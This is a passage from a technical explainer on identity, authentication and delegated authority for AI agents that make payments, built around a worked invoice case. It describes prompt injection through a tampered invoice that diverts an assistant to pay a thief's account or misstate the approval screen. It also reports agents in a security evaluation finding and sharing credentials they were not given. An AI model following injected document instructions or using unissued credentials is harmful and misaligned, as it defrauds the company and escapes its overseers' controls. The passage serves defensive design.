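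A separate device helps if the agent can't access it. Security also depends on where the user enters the code. If Maya's phone displays a code and she types it into the chat, the assistant could submit it with a different payment. If she instead types a code from the payment page into her phone, the phone sends the confirmation to the payment service without going through the assistant.

Attackers have also exploited simple "approve" prompts by sending repeated sign-in requests until the user accepted one to make them stop. NIST therefore no longer accepts prompts that only ask the user to compare codes and approve, and requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other. It also bars email for this purpose. These rules cover sign-ins rather than payments, but payment approvals would have the same weaknesses, especially since people accept many permission prompts without much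 thought.

A passkey on a hardware token that requires a touch is harder for software to use secretly. But malware on the laptop could wait for Maya to touch the token for one purpose and use the response for another. The response therefore has to identify the payment as well as show that someone was present.

### Binding the approval to one payment

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose computing a digest of the whole transaction and attaching the approval to that. A digest is a short value that a hash function computes from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. In simplified form:

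d = H(payer, payee, account, amount, currency, nonce, expiry).

H is the hash function, and the nonce is a value used in only one transaction. All parties must encode the fields the same way, or identical payments could produce different digests. Maya's device signs d when she approves. Before paying, the service recomputes d from the instruction it is about to carry out. It pays only if the two values match, her signature is valid, the expiry time has not passed and the nonce is unused.

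If the assistant changes £1,840 to £18,400 or replaces Arden's account number, the digest changes and the approval no longer applies. The expiry time prevents the assistant from using the approval next month, after Maya has settled the invoice another way.

To keep an approval single-use, the service has to check it and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the instruction that arrive together could both pass the check before the service records the nonce as used. After a timeout, the assistant may not know whether the payment went through. In the dashboard example, Biometric Update recommends that an identical retry return the original tracking number without creating a second request. A payment service that did the same would stop a retry from paying Arden twice.

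*Provable Authority* was written by people who work for ChainIT, which sells the system, and it describes a design without testing it. But the basic idea is older. EU payment rules that took effect in 2019 introduced a similar requirement, called dynamic linking, which ties the authentication code for a remote payment to its amount and payee.

### When the display misleads the approver

The digest protects whatever Maya signs, even if she misunderstood it. An assistant that has read a malicious invoice might write "Pay Arden Supplies £1,840" on the approval screen while submitting a thief's account number. If Maya approved, her signature would be valid and the service would pay the thief.

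The payment service should therefore write the approval message itself, from the same data it uses to compute the digest, and send it directly to Maya's phone. An ordinary passkey prompt is not enough because it shows the website's name but not the payment, so Maya would have to rely on the surrounding page for the payment details. Blackburn and colleagues note that this problem predates agents. Two people can approve a payment on a screen that does not match the file later sent to the bank.

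Even an accurate screen can mislead. Few people remember a supplier's account number, so Maya may see "Arden Supplies", recognise the amount and approve without noticing that the account number is different. A warning that the account differs from the one in the supplier register would help, but Maya may still assume that Arden has changed banks, and the screen can't show her who owns the account.

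### What proof each step of the invoice case needs

| Action | Sufficient proof from people | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 4417 | Maya's current AAL2 session | NIST defines the level; its use for invoices is a judgement from risk |
| Pay £1,840 to Arden's account in the register | A phishing-resistant AAL2 sign-in, and Maya's approval of this exact payment on a device that the assistant cannot use | NIST defines the sign-in; the approval is a judgement from risk, with dynamic linking as a precedent |
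| Change Arden's account in the register | An AAL3 sign-in by someone authorised to edit the register, approval of the exact change, and confirmation from Arden through contact details already on file | NIST's dam example supports a higher level for riskier changes; the rest is a judgement from risk |
| Grant an administrator role | An AAL3 sign-in by an existing administrator entitled to assign the role, and approval naming the recipient, role and expiry | As above |

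The standard supports only part of this table. NIST defines what each level requires but leaves each service to choose the minimum for its own functions. It sets no level for paying £1,840 or for approvals by people supervising agents. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues were still asking how to link an agent's identity to that of a person who authorises its actions.

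A second confirmation would add little when the assistant is only reading the invoice, because reading can't move money and the AAL2 sign-in already keeps out someone who has only Maya's password.

It is harder to decide whether the payment needs confirmation. Blackburn and colleagues would let an agent pay without further confirmation within limits a person has set in advance. This is reasonable for small, routine payments to known accounts, since a thief gains nothing from money that goes to Arden. But the company then relies on the session and the assistant to pick the right invoice and pay it only once. For a payment of £1,840, checking this seems worth a few seconds of Maya's time.

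Stronger sign-in alone cannot establish that the new account belongs to Arden. Maya could use a hardware key, read every digit and still approve a thief's account, because the key only verifies her identity. Someone has to confirm the change with Arden, using a phone number the company already had rather than one from the invoice. Blackburn and colleagues also treat a changed destination as outside the agent's authority and require approval from a person with independent authority.

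Maya cannot approve the administrator role, however strongly she authenticates, because she is not entitled to assign it. An existing administrator could approve it, but paying an invoice is not a reason to. The company should also check how its administrators recover their accounts. If two emailed codes can replace an administrator's hardware key, an attacker who obtains the codes doesn't need the key. Proofing administrators at IAL3 would close this route by requiring a biometric comparison before recovery.

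## Verifying which agent is acting

Maya's approval shows the payment service that she wants Arden paid, but the instruction to pay comes from a program. The service needs evidence that this program is the company's assistant, not a thief's script or the document-reading agent that someone installed from outside. The same evidence lets the company trace a bad payment to one agent and block that agent without locking Maya's account.

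### What "the assistant" refers to

Evidence about an agent can concern the company that runs it, the model, the configuration, the running process or the machine, and verifying one of these does little to verify the others.

| What is identified | In the invoice case | Possible evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Maya's employer | A certificate or signed statement in the company's name | Which of the company's agents is acting |
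| Model | The language model that the assistant calls | A hash of the model's weights or, for a hosted model, the vendor's version name | Which instructions and tools the agent has |
| Configuration | The assistant's standing instructions, tools and settings | A hash of the configuration files | Whether the company started this copy |
| Running instance | The process that handles Maya's request | A short-lived workload certificate | What the process has read and will do next |
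| Machine | The server that runs the process | A signed report from a security chip | Which program on the server sent the request |

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws similar distinctions and warns that confusing the levels leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. For example, a model card is a developer's description of a model's training data and test results. It gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described.

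For a payment, the service mainly needs to recognise the running instance, because the instance sends the request. If money goes missing, Arden and the bank will deal with the operator, since an agent has no legal standing.

### Shared keys and self-declared names

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each call to a service. It proves only that the caller has the string. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, says that any person or program with the key can make the call, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the assistant and the document-reading agent share a key, the payment service cannot tell them apart, and the company cannot cancel one agent's access without cutting off the other.

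Many organisations still run agents on shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% do so and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. Other companies let the agent use a person's login, which is convenient for an agent on a laptop but makes its actions look like the user's in the logs.

Agents can also obtain credentials that nobody gave them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that OpenAI agents in a security evaluation found working credentials for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and shared access information with each other. A service that checks only whether a credential is valid cannot detect when an agent is using one issued to someone else.

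Some services ask agents to identify themselves. Amazon's terms require shopping agents to include a short text in their web requests, and Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse, which does not send one. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* argues that a fixed text proves little, because nothing protects it from tampering or ties it to the sender. An impostor can copy the text, and an agent that omits it may look like an ordinary customer. The text still lets a shop count visits from honest agents or set separate rules for them.

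An operator can make an agent's description harder to forge by listing the agent's name, abilities and address in a file and signing it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the operator signed the description and that nobody has changed it since. But the description may still be untrue, and an impostor can download the signed file and present an exact copy. To show that it is the agent described, a caller also has to prove that it holds a key named in the file.

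### A certificate for the running process

A workload certificate ties a name to a key held by one running program. Companies already use such certificates for ordinary software. The usual open standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, and a program called SPIRE implements it. SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper on each machine. With a typical set-up, the assistant would get its certificate as follows:

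1. An administrator registers the name "invoice-assistant" on the SPIRE server, with the conditions that a process must meet to receive it. These might specify the machine, the operating-system account and the hash of the software package.
2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider or a key in the machine's security chip.
3. The assistant starts and asks the helper for an identity. It needs no password or key to do this.
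4. The helper asks the operating system which process made the request and looks up that process's account and software package.
5. If these match the registered conditions, the assistant receives a private key and a certificate with its name, signed by the server.
6. The certificate expires after a short time, an hour by default, and the helper replaces it before then.

When the assistant connects to the payment service, it presents the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The company does not have to store long-lived secrets in the assistant's configuration, where thieves most often find them.

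The certificate is only as specific as the conditions in the first step. If the administrator requires only that the process run under the finance department's account, the document-reading agent will qualify for the assistant's name whenever it runs under that account. An attacker who takes over the whole machine can collect every identity registered for it. SPIFFE can issue the identity as a signed token instead of a certificate, but anyone who copies the token can use it until it expires.

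### What key binding adds when a thief has the token

Suppose a programmer turns on detailed logging while fixing the assistant, and the log records an access token for the payment service. A thief reads the log and sends a payment instruction from another computer. If this is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, the service will treat the thief as the assistant until the token expires. A token bound to a key prevents this because the log doesn't contain the key.

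One method is mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. Under RFC 8705, a 2020 extension to OAuth, the issuing server puts a hash of the assistant's certificate in the token. The payment service hashes the certificate presented on the current connection and refuses the token if the two hashes differ. Someone who steals the token could present a copy of the assistant's certificate, which is public, but could not complete the connection without the matching private key.

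Since the hash covers the whole certificate, a token stops working when the assistant's certificate is renewed. An assistant whose certificate is renewed every hour therefore needs new tokens every hour. Mutual TLS is also harder to use when a proxy in front of the payment service ends the encrypted connection, because the proxy has to pass on the certificate details in a way that callers cannot fake.

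DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which RFC 9449 standardised in 2023, moves the proof into the request itself. The assistant creates a key pair, and the issuing server stores a hash of the public key in the token. With each request, the assistant sends a small signed proof that contains its public key, the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. Let T be the token, b the key hash stored in it, K the public key in the proof and a the token hash in the proof. The service accepts the request only if

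H(K) = b and H(T) = a,

where H is the hash function, and if the signature is valid under K, the method and address match the request, and the proof is recent. A thief with only the token cannot produce such a proof.

If the log also recorded a proof, the thief could try to reuse it. The time limit and a record of used numbers can guard against this, as they do for Maya's approval. But the proof does not cover the body of the request, where a payment instruction names the account, so a thief who intercepted a fresh proof before the service received it could still attach it to an instruction with a different payee. An approval bound to the exact payment would reveal the change.

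Neither method helps if the private key is in the same log. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes keeping keys in a separate program, perhaps backed by hardware, that returns signatures but never the keys. The language model's context would then never contain a key, so an injected instruction could not make the model print one. The protection depends on how carefully the separate program is built.

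### Attesting the hardware and software

Hardware attestation provides evidence about the machine and the software on it. As the machine starts, a security chip records a hash of each piece of software that loads. The payment service, or a checking service it trusts, sends a fresh random value. The chip signs that value together with the recorded hashes, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The checker compares the hashes with those of software the company has approved.

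An attestation report can expose an altered copy of the assistant's program, which would otherwise receive a certificate if the registered conditions were loose. It can also show that the private key is in a particular chip, so nobody has moved it to another machine. But the hashes will still match if an attacker exploits a flaw in approved software after start-up. The report also omits anything unmeasured, such as instructions the assistant downloads later.

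If the assistant runs on the company's server but sends its text to a model at another company, attestation of the server identifies the program that makes the call but not the model that answers.

### Why a diverted agent still authenticates

None of these methods can detect that an agent has been tricked. When the assistant reads the tampered invoice and decides to pay the thief, it is running on the right machine, from approved software, with its own certificate and key. The request passes every check described so far because it comes from the assistant. Otsuka and colleagues make this point about workload certificates, which show that a trusted process is on the connection but don't guarantee what it will do next.

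Hashing an agent's configuration doesn't detect prompt injection, because the injected text arrives in a document and leaves the agent's standing instructions unchanged. Keeping the signing key in a separate program prevents theft of the key, but an agent diverted by injected text can still request signatures from that program.

A company should therefore use agent authentication to keep out other callers and to attribute actions. After a theft, a separate identity for each agent lets investigators find the process that read the PDF, stop it and review its other payments. Deciding whether to allow the payment is a separate step that requires facts about the payee and Maya's request.

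### Updates, copies and short-lived sub-agents

A vendor may replace the model behind the assistant without changing the assistant's name or certificate. The new model may be more capable, or may more readily follow instructions it finds in documents. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, uses the term "identity drift" for a change in an agent's capabilities while its authorisation stays the same. A company can record the model version and a hash of the configuration with the agent's registration, and require a new review when either changes. This works only if the vendor always gives a new version a new name. If every small edit to the instructions triggers a review, staff will probably start approving the edits without reading them.

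An operator can start a thousand instances of the assistant from one configuration. SPIFFE gives each instance a certificate, but the instances usually share a name, so a log that records only "invoice-assistant" does not show which one paid Arden. Logging the certificate's serial number would identify the instance, unless someone has copied both the certificate and its private key. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without binding it to hardware.

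Sub-agents are even harder to verify because the assistant may create one inside its own process to compare two invoices, then discard it seconds later. SPIRE's helper identifies processes, so it can't distinguish the sub-agent from the assistant. The operator can run sub-agents in separate containers, which is somewhat slower, or rely on the assistant to label their requests, in which case the payment service has to trust the assistant to label them correctly. An hour-long certificate may also remain valid long after the sub-agent that used it is gone. NIST's blog post notes that companies often deploy short-lived agents without giving them equally short-lived credentials.

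### What the agent protocols require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources. Authorisation is optional in its revision of 25 November 2025, but a web-based tool server that uses it must follow OAuth 2.1 and check that each access token was issued for that server. The server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass the agent's token on to them. For a tool that runs on the user's own computer, the agent's software should instead take credentials from its local environment, in practice often an API key.

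These rules stop a token for the invoice store from working at the payment service, but they do not require mutual TLS or DPoP, so a thief can still use a stolen token at the server it was meant for. They also identify the application but not the specific instance. An application gives its name and version when it connects, and the protocol does not verify them. The revision lets an application use a web address it controls as its identifier, but warns that a program on a user's own computer can impersonate another by giving that program's address.

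In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced for messages between agents, each agent has a description called an agent card. Since version 0.3, released in July 2025, operators have been able to sign these cards and to list mutual TLS as an accepted way to authenticate. Signing is optional. An agent must authenticate every request it receives, but its operator chooses the method, so a company can comply with A2A by checking certificates or by checking an API key.

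Otsuka and colleagues rate both protocols as partial solutions. They note that MCP deliberately leaves identity out of scope, and that A2A's signatures protect the card's integrity but leave gaps in token lifetime, scope and consent. Of the protocols they assess, they consider only SPIFFE and the related WIMSE standards ready for production, and only for identity. Both MCP and A2A are still changing, so a company should check which version its software uses.

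### What NIST has settled so far

In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether its identity should be fixed or change with each task, and whether that identity should be tied to particular hardware or software. They listed MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE among the standards under consideration. The proposed project would begin with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

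Comments closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session notice, reports more than 600 formal responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports about 650, most with dozens of pages attached. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has since released a summary of the comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI). Galluzzo told a conference audience that the community was divided over whether to adapt or replace existing standards, with more people in favour of adapting them. The project now also covers agents that consumers use.

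Responses to a separate NIST request, on agent security in general, were similar. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus that the guidelines for people's digital identities are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that existing security principles still apply but need adapting.

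*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards do not fully meet every principle and plans a practice guide with worked examples.

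In its August blog post, NIST recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for a single service and says DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft. In September, it also finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026). NIST considers SPIFFE and OAuth usable now for agents inside a company. Consumer agents are harder to verify because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer if they share a password.

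NIST has not provided an assurance scale for agents like the one it uses for people's sign-ins. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), by the digital credential software company SpruceID, asks for one. Until it exists, a company can say that its assistant uses key-bound tokens, but cannot cite a recognised assurance level that they meet.

### Enterprise certificates or decentralised identifiers

The argument for enterprise certificates is that Maya's employer runs the servers, knows which agents it has started and can remove an agent's registration when it retires that agent. The tools exist, and the company already has reason to accept its own authority's certificates in its payment service. Using the certificates with other companies is harder, because a supplier has no reason to trust that authority until the two companies exchange keys and agree on what each name means. Maya's employer would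 have to repeat this with every new partner.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials are meant for such cases. A DID points to a document listing its holder's public keys. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder, such as "this agent acts for Arden Supplies". Some formats let an agent reveal only the facts that a recipient needs. Arden's agent could send the credential with an invoice and sign a random value to show that it controls the DID. Maya's employer could check both signatures without an account on Arden's systems. SpruceID argues that OAuth and SPIFFE do not fully provide this portability, and recommends giving each agent a lasting identity and separate, short-lived credentials for what it may do.

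Anyone can create a DID, including a thief who names his agent after Arden, so a DID does not establish who is behind it. The recipient has to trust whoever signed the credential and whichever directory supplied the document. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that some of the trust moves to the directory. They also describe a simpler option, in which each agent has its own subdomain and an ordinary web certificate. This option uses existing infrastructure but makes domain registrars the central authorities.

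Inside one company, DIDs would add new software without solving any problem that certificates don't already solve. They make more sense between companies that have no prior arrangement, provided they can agree on which issuers to trust. SpruceID suggested that NIST run a demonstration comparing credentials with ordinary OAuth delegation. That seems sensible, because much of the case for credentials comes from firms that sell them.

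### Matching the method to the action

Stronger methods take more work to run, so a company has reason to save them for actions that could do serious damage. No standard sets minimum methods for these actions, so the choices below are judgements based on risk. These methods are in addition to the sign-ins and approvals that each action needs from people.

| Action | Harm if the wrong agent acts | Suitable proof of the agent |
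|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's public price list | Very little | A self-declared name |
| Read invoice 4417 | Disclosure of Arden's details | A short-lived token for the invoice store, issued to the assistant alone |
| Accept an invoice from Arden's own agent | A false invoice enters the system | A credential naming Arden, from an issuer the company trusts, and proof that the agent holds the matching key |
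| Pay £1,840 to Arden's account in the register | Loss of the payment | A workload certificate with narrow conditions, and a token bound to a key by mutual TLS or DPoP |
| Change Arden's account in the register | Later payments go to a thief | The same, with hardware attestation and a reviewed configuration, and only for an agent that does not read invoices |
| Grant an administrator role | Control of the whole register | None; an administrator should do this without an agent |

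## Passing authority to an agent and withdrawing it

A certificate identifies the calling agent to the payment service, but it doesn't give the assistant the right to spend the company's money. Maya has that right, up to her limit. She must pass part of it to the assistant for invoice 4417, and the company must be able to withdraw what she passed on.

### Impersonation and delegation

The easiest method is to give the assistant Maya's own credential, such as her password or a token that names only her. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the standard for OAuth token exchange, calls this impersonation. The payment service can't distinguish the assistant from Maya. The company can limit the credential to certain actions or a short time, but the log still won't show whether Maya or the assistant acted. With delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity and the token names both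 it and Maya.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends replacing impersonation with explicit delegation. This is difficult for agents that work through a browser. An assistant that clicks through the payment site in Maya's signed-in browser uses her session, so it bypasses any controls that depend on the agent having its own token.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that would let an outside service verify that a caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. The credential builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related sign-in protocol. It contains the agent's identity and properties, information about the user, and the agent's permissions with the contexts in which they apply.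 Someone could give an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, and a service could then stop the assistant from using work documents to fill in a personal form.

Listing an agent's properties in its credential goes further than ordinary OAuth. In one hypothetical case, a physician's text-only agent signs in to a medical portal with basic credentials. The portal gives it the full record, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone, and the physician overlooks its standard caveat. If the credential had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have requested a human review. A signed list can still be wrong, because an operator may not know all of its agent's weaknesses.

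### Exchanging Maya's token for a narrower one

Token exchange is the standard way to obtain an OAuth token that names both parties. It depends on an authorisation server, the service that issues the company's access tokens. For invoice 4417, it could work like this:

1. Maya signs in, and the server issues a token about her. A field called `may_act` names the assistant as an agent that may act for her.
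2. The assistant authenticates to the server with its own certificate and sends two tokens, Maya's and one that identifies the assistant. It also names the service it wants to call and the access it wants.
3. The server validates both tokens and checks the request against `may_act` and the company's policy.
4. If everything matches, the server signs a new token for the payment service.

In readable form, the new token might contain these fields:

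| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | company-sign-in | The server that issued the token |
| `sub` | maya | The person whose authority the token carries |
| `act.sub` | invoice-assistant | The agent using that authority |
| `client_id` | finance-app | The registered application that requested the token |
| `aud` | payment-service | The service that should accept it |
| `scope` | payments | The kind of access |
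| `exp` | 10:05 | The time at which it expires |

The company can also bind the token to the assistant's key, so that a stolen copy can't be used without it. If the assistant sends only Maya's token, the server has no agent to name, so it can only issue a token that lets the assistant impersonate her. If the server doesn't require the assistant to authenticate, anyone who steals Maya's token can exchange it for others.

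The standard allows the new token to carry less authority than the original but does not require it. The company's server policy determines whether the token's authority is reduced and whether the token names the agent. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal rather than an agreed standard, notes that existing specifications represent agents inconsistently, so companies have to rely on their own conventions. The proposal would keep the application, the person and the agent in separate fields, as in the table.

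### Naming one payment

A scope of "payments" is too broad for this task, because it doesn't specify an amount or a payee. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, published in 2023, define Rich Authorization Requests, which replace the single word with a structured description. For Arden's invoice, the description might be:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
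  "locations": ["payment-service"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "1840.00"},
  "creditorName": "Arden Supplies",
  "creditorAccount": "00-00-00 12345678",
  "invoice": "4417"
}]
```

The authorisation server uses these details to ask for Maya's consent and attaches them to the token. The payment service then compares them with the instruction it receives. The authorisation server must reject a request that contains an unknown type or field, so a request with a misspelled amount field fails instead of producing a token with no limit.

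A badly grouped request can still grant too much, because a single description grants every combination of the values in its common fields. Suppose a developer lists the actions "read" and "write" together with the data types "invoices" and "supplier register". The agent receives all four combinations, including the right to change the register. To let the agent read both but write only to invoices, the developer needs two separate descriptions.

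The standard also has no general way to determine whether one request is narrower than another. Permission to write includes permission to read in some systems but not in others, so the server needs comparison rules for each type of request. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft extension, notes that applications cannot look up what a type requires, so developers have to agree on it separately. Doing so is manageable for one company's payment service but becomes harder with every outside service that an agent uses.

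### Three limits on the same payment

Maya's account allows payments of up to £10,000. Suppose the company also sets a ceiling of £2,000 on any payment by the assistant, whoever asks for it. Let U be the set of payments that Maya's account allows, A the set that the company allows the assistant to make, and G the set that Maya has granted for this task. The assistant may make only the payments in

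E = U ∩ A ∩ G,

which means those that all three sets contain.

| Source of the limit | Amount | Payee | Number of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's account (U) | Up to £10,000 each | Any | Any |
| The assistant's ceiling (A) | Up to £2,000 each | Any | Any |
| The grant for invoice 4417 (G) | £1,840 | Arden's registered account | One |
| Effective permission (E) | £1,840 | Arden's registered account | One |

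A payment of £1,840 to a thief's account is within U and A, so only the grant excludes it. An invoice for £2,300 would be within Maya's limit but above the assistant's, so she would have to pay it herself.

The ceiling is separate because the company may trust Maya more than it trusts the software. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at Immuta, which sells data-access controls, argues that agents should not inherit all of their users' access. An agent may use a permission in a way that nobody anticipated when granting it.

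These limits can change while the token is valid. If the authorisation server calculates E at 10:00 and the company cuts Maya's limit to £1,000 at 10:02, the token will still allow £1,840. The payment service should therefore look up U and A when the payment arrives, and take only G from the token.

An agent that works for a whole team doesn't act for a single user. South points out that OAuth was designed for individual users, and that no popular protocol supports agents shared by people with different permissions. Giving the agent everyone's access recreates the shared-account problem, but limiting it to the permissions they all share could make it useless to a manager. The service needs to identify whose request each call serves and apply that person's limits.

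### Read access to one file

The document-reading agent has to extract the amount from the invoice PDF. If the assistant forwarded its own token, the document agent would also receive the right to make the payment. Instead, the assistant can ask the authorisation server for another token exchange, provided that Maya's grant includes reading the file and lets the assistant pass on that right. The new token would name Maya as the user, the document agent as the current actor and the assistant as the previous one. It would permit only reading invoice-4417.pdf.

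Rich Authorization Requests can describe access to a folder or a single file. Access to Arden's whole folder would be simpler to set up, but it would include the twelve earlier invoices and might include any file added before the token expires.

Jones and colleagues treat the list of previous actors only as a record and forbid services from using it in access decisions, which may depend only on the current actor and the token's main fields. Suppose the company wants to block any payment request that has passed through an agent that reads outside documents. The payment service could see the document agent in the list but could not refuse the payment for that reason and still follow the standard. The authorisation server would have to refuse the exchange before the request reached the payment service.

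The narrow token stops the document agent from changing the supplier register directly, whatever instructions the PDF contains. It does not stop the agent from passing those instructions to another agent that can change the register.

### Narrowing a token without asking the server

Attenuation means passing on a credential with fewer permissions than the original. Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server each time, but a chained token lets an agent attenuate a credential without contacting the server. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents one chained-token design, the Agent Identity Protocol, with implementations in Python and Rust.

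An AIP token for a chain of agents consists of signed blocks. The user's system signs the first, which sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of hand-offs. Each agent that passes work on adds a block naming the next agent and its permissions, and signs it with its own key. If Pᵢ is the set of permissions in block i, a valid chain must satisfy

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Pₙ.

A block can remove permissions but cannot add them, raise the budget or extend the expiry time. The blocks are linked by their signatures, so an agent cannot regain the original permissions by deleting the block that restricts it.

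In Prakash's example, a user asks an agent to research climate policy. The user's system creates a token that permits search and email, with a $5 budget, up to three hand-offs and an expiry time of 30 minutes. The agent passes the work to a specialist, adding a block to the token that permits only search, cuts the budget to $1 and gives the reason for the hand-off. The search server fetches the public keys, verifies both signatures and checks the combined limits. When the specialist finishes, it can add a block that records the cost and a hash of the result, though this shows only who made the claim, not whether it is true.

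AIP adds little processing time. A token for a single call is 356 bytes, and the Rust code verifies it in 0.049 milliseconds. In the chained format, each hand-off adds 340 to 380 bytes. A token with five hand-offs is still under 2.5 kilobytes, and either implementation verifies it in less than a millisecond. Prakash also ran a two-agent task ten times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, AIP accounted for 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. Everything except the model ran on one computer, so the results do not show how AIP would perform across a busy network.

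The security tests are less informative. Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts, but repeating the same attack adds little because the check always works the same way. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They missed hand-offs beyond the permitted number and hand-offs with no stated reason, which was almost guaranteed because ordinary tokens have no rules about either. An agent could satisfy AIP's rule about reasons by writing "task". None of the tests covered an agent that misused permissions it really had, which Prakash places outside the token's scope.

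AIP's default rules would also be too coarse for the invoice case. They check the tool's name, the budget, the number of hand-offs and the time, so they could not restrict the document agent to one PDF unless the company created a separate tool for that file. AIP's more expressive rules could probably check the file name, but they are harder to write and verify.

Budgets apply to each token separately. An agent with a $5 budget could give ten sub-agents $1 each, and every token would be valid even though the total is $10. The software that runs the agents has to track their combined spending.

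### Central server or chained token

In token exchange, the authorisation server can list previous actors in the new token, so Prakash's claim that the new token has no record of the earlier chain is not always true. However, the recipient relies on the server for the accuracy of that list, whereas in a chained token each agent signs its own hand-off.

A central server can use current information each time it exchanges a token. If Maya loses her payment rights at 9:00, the server can refuse to issue a token for the document agent at 9:01. With AIP, the assistant could still add a block to the token it already holds. But agents cannot obtain new tokens while the central server is down, and each exchange requires a network call.

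Chained tokens are more attractive when work crosses company boundaries. A server at another company can verify an AIP token using public keys from the issuer's website, without contacting the issuer's authorisation server. The server must still decide whether that issuer may grant access to the resource. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one hand-off well, but no deployed standard lets services verify a longer chain back to a person.

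A central server is the better choice for Maya's employer. The company already controls the agents and services involved, and checking a payment against her current permissions is worth one extra network call. Prakash has not compared AIP with a working OAuth system and lists this as a next step, so claims that AIP would perform better in practice are untested.

### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

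The company may need to withdraw the assistant's authority because Maya has cancelled the task, changed jobs or noticed something wrong. If the payment service checks only a token's signature and expiry time, it will not learn about the withdrawal. Let r be the number of calls per minute and L the token's lifetime in minutes. If the company withdraws the grant just after the server issues the token, the agent can make up to

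N = rL

more calls. At 120 calls a minute, that is 7,200 calls for a 60-minute token and 600 for a 5-minute token. If the withdrawal comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is half as many.

With introspection, the service checks with the authorisation server whether a token is still active. The response can also include the details of the permitted payment. Checking before every call makes withdrawal almost immediate, but the service depends on the authorisation server being available. Caching each response briefly reduces queries but brings back some of the delay.

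The authorisation server can also notify services of changes, such as a revoked session, using standard messages defined in the OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). The receiving service still has to work out which tokens the message affects and stop accepting them. If the message is lost, those tokens keep working until they expire, so short token lifetimes are still useful as a fallback.

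The table compares these methods for an agent making 120 calls a minute. The 30-second memory and the 2-second delivery time are assumptions.

| Method | Maximum delay | Calls after withdrawal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 7,200 | None beyond the check |
| Signature check, 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 600 | 12 new tokens an hour |
| Introspection, answers kept for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 | Up to 2 queries a minute |
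| Introspection before every call | Almost none | At most the call in progress | 120 queries a minute |
| CAEP message that arrives in 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 4 | A notification link to each service |

Even the 5-minute token would be dangerous if it allowed repeated payments, because 600 payments of £2,000 would total £1.2 million. The grant for invoice 4417 allows only one payment, provided that the payment service marks the grant as used.

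The delay a company can accept depends on the action. Blackburn and colleagues would allow a recent stored status for low-risk payments and require a live check for high-risk ones. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) makes the freshness of the revocation data an explicit input to every verification. A 5-minute token could reasonably be enough for reading invoice 4417, but the payment justifies a live query.

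### Access that survives withdrawal

Revoking the assistant's token does not automatically revoke the one the assistant obtained for the document agent. Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a one-time event that does not tightly link the old and new tokens. A system may pass on the revocation, but the standard does not require it.

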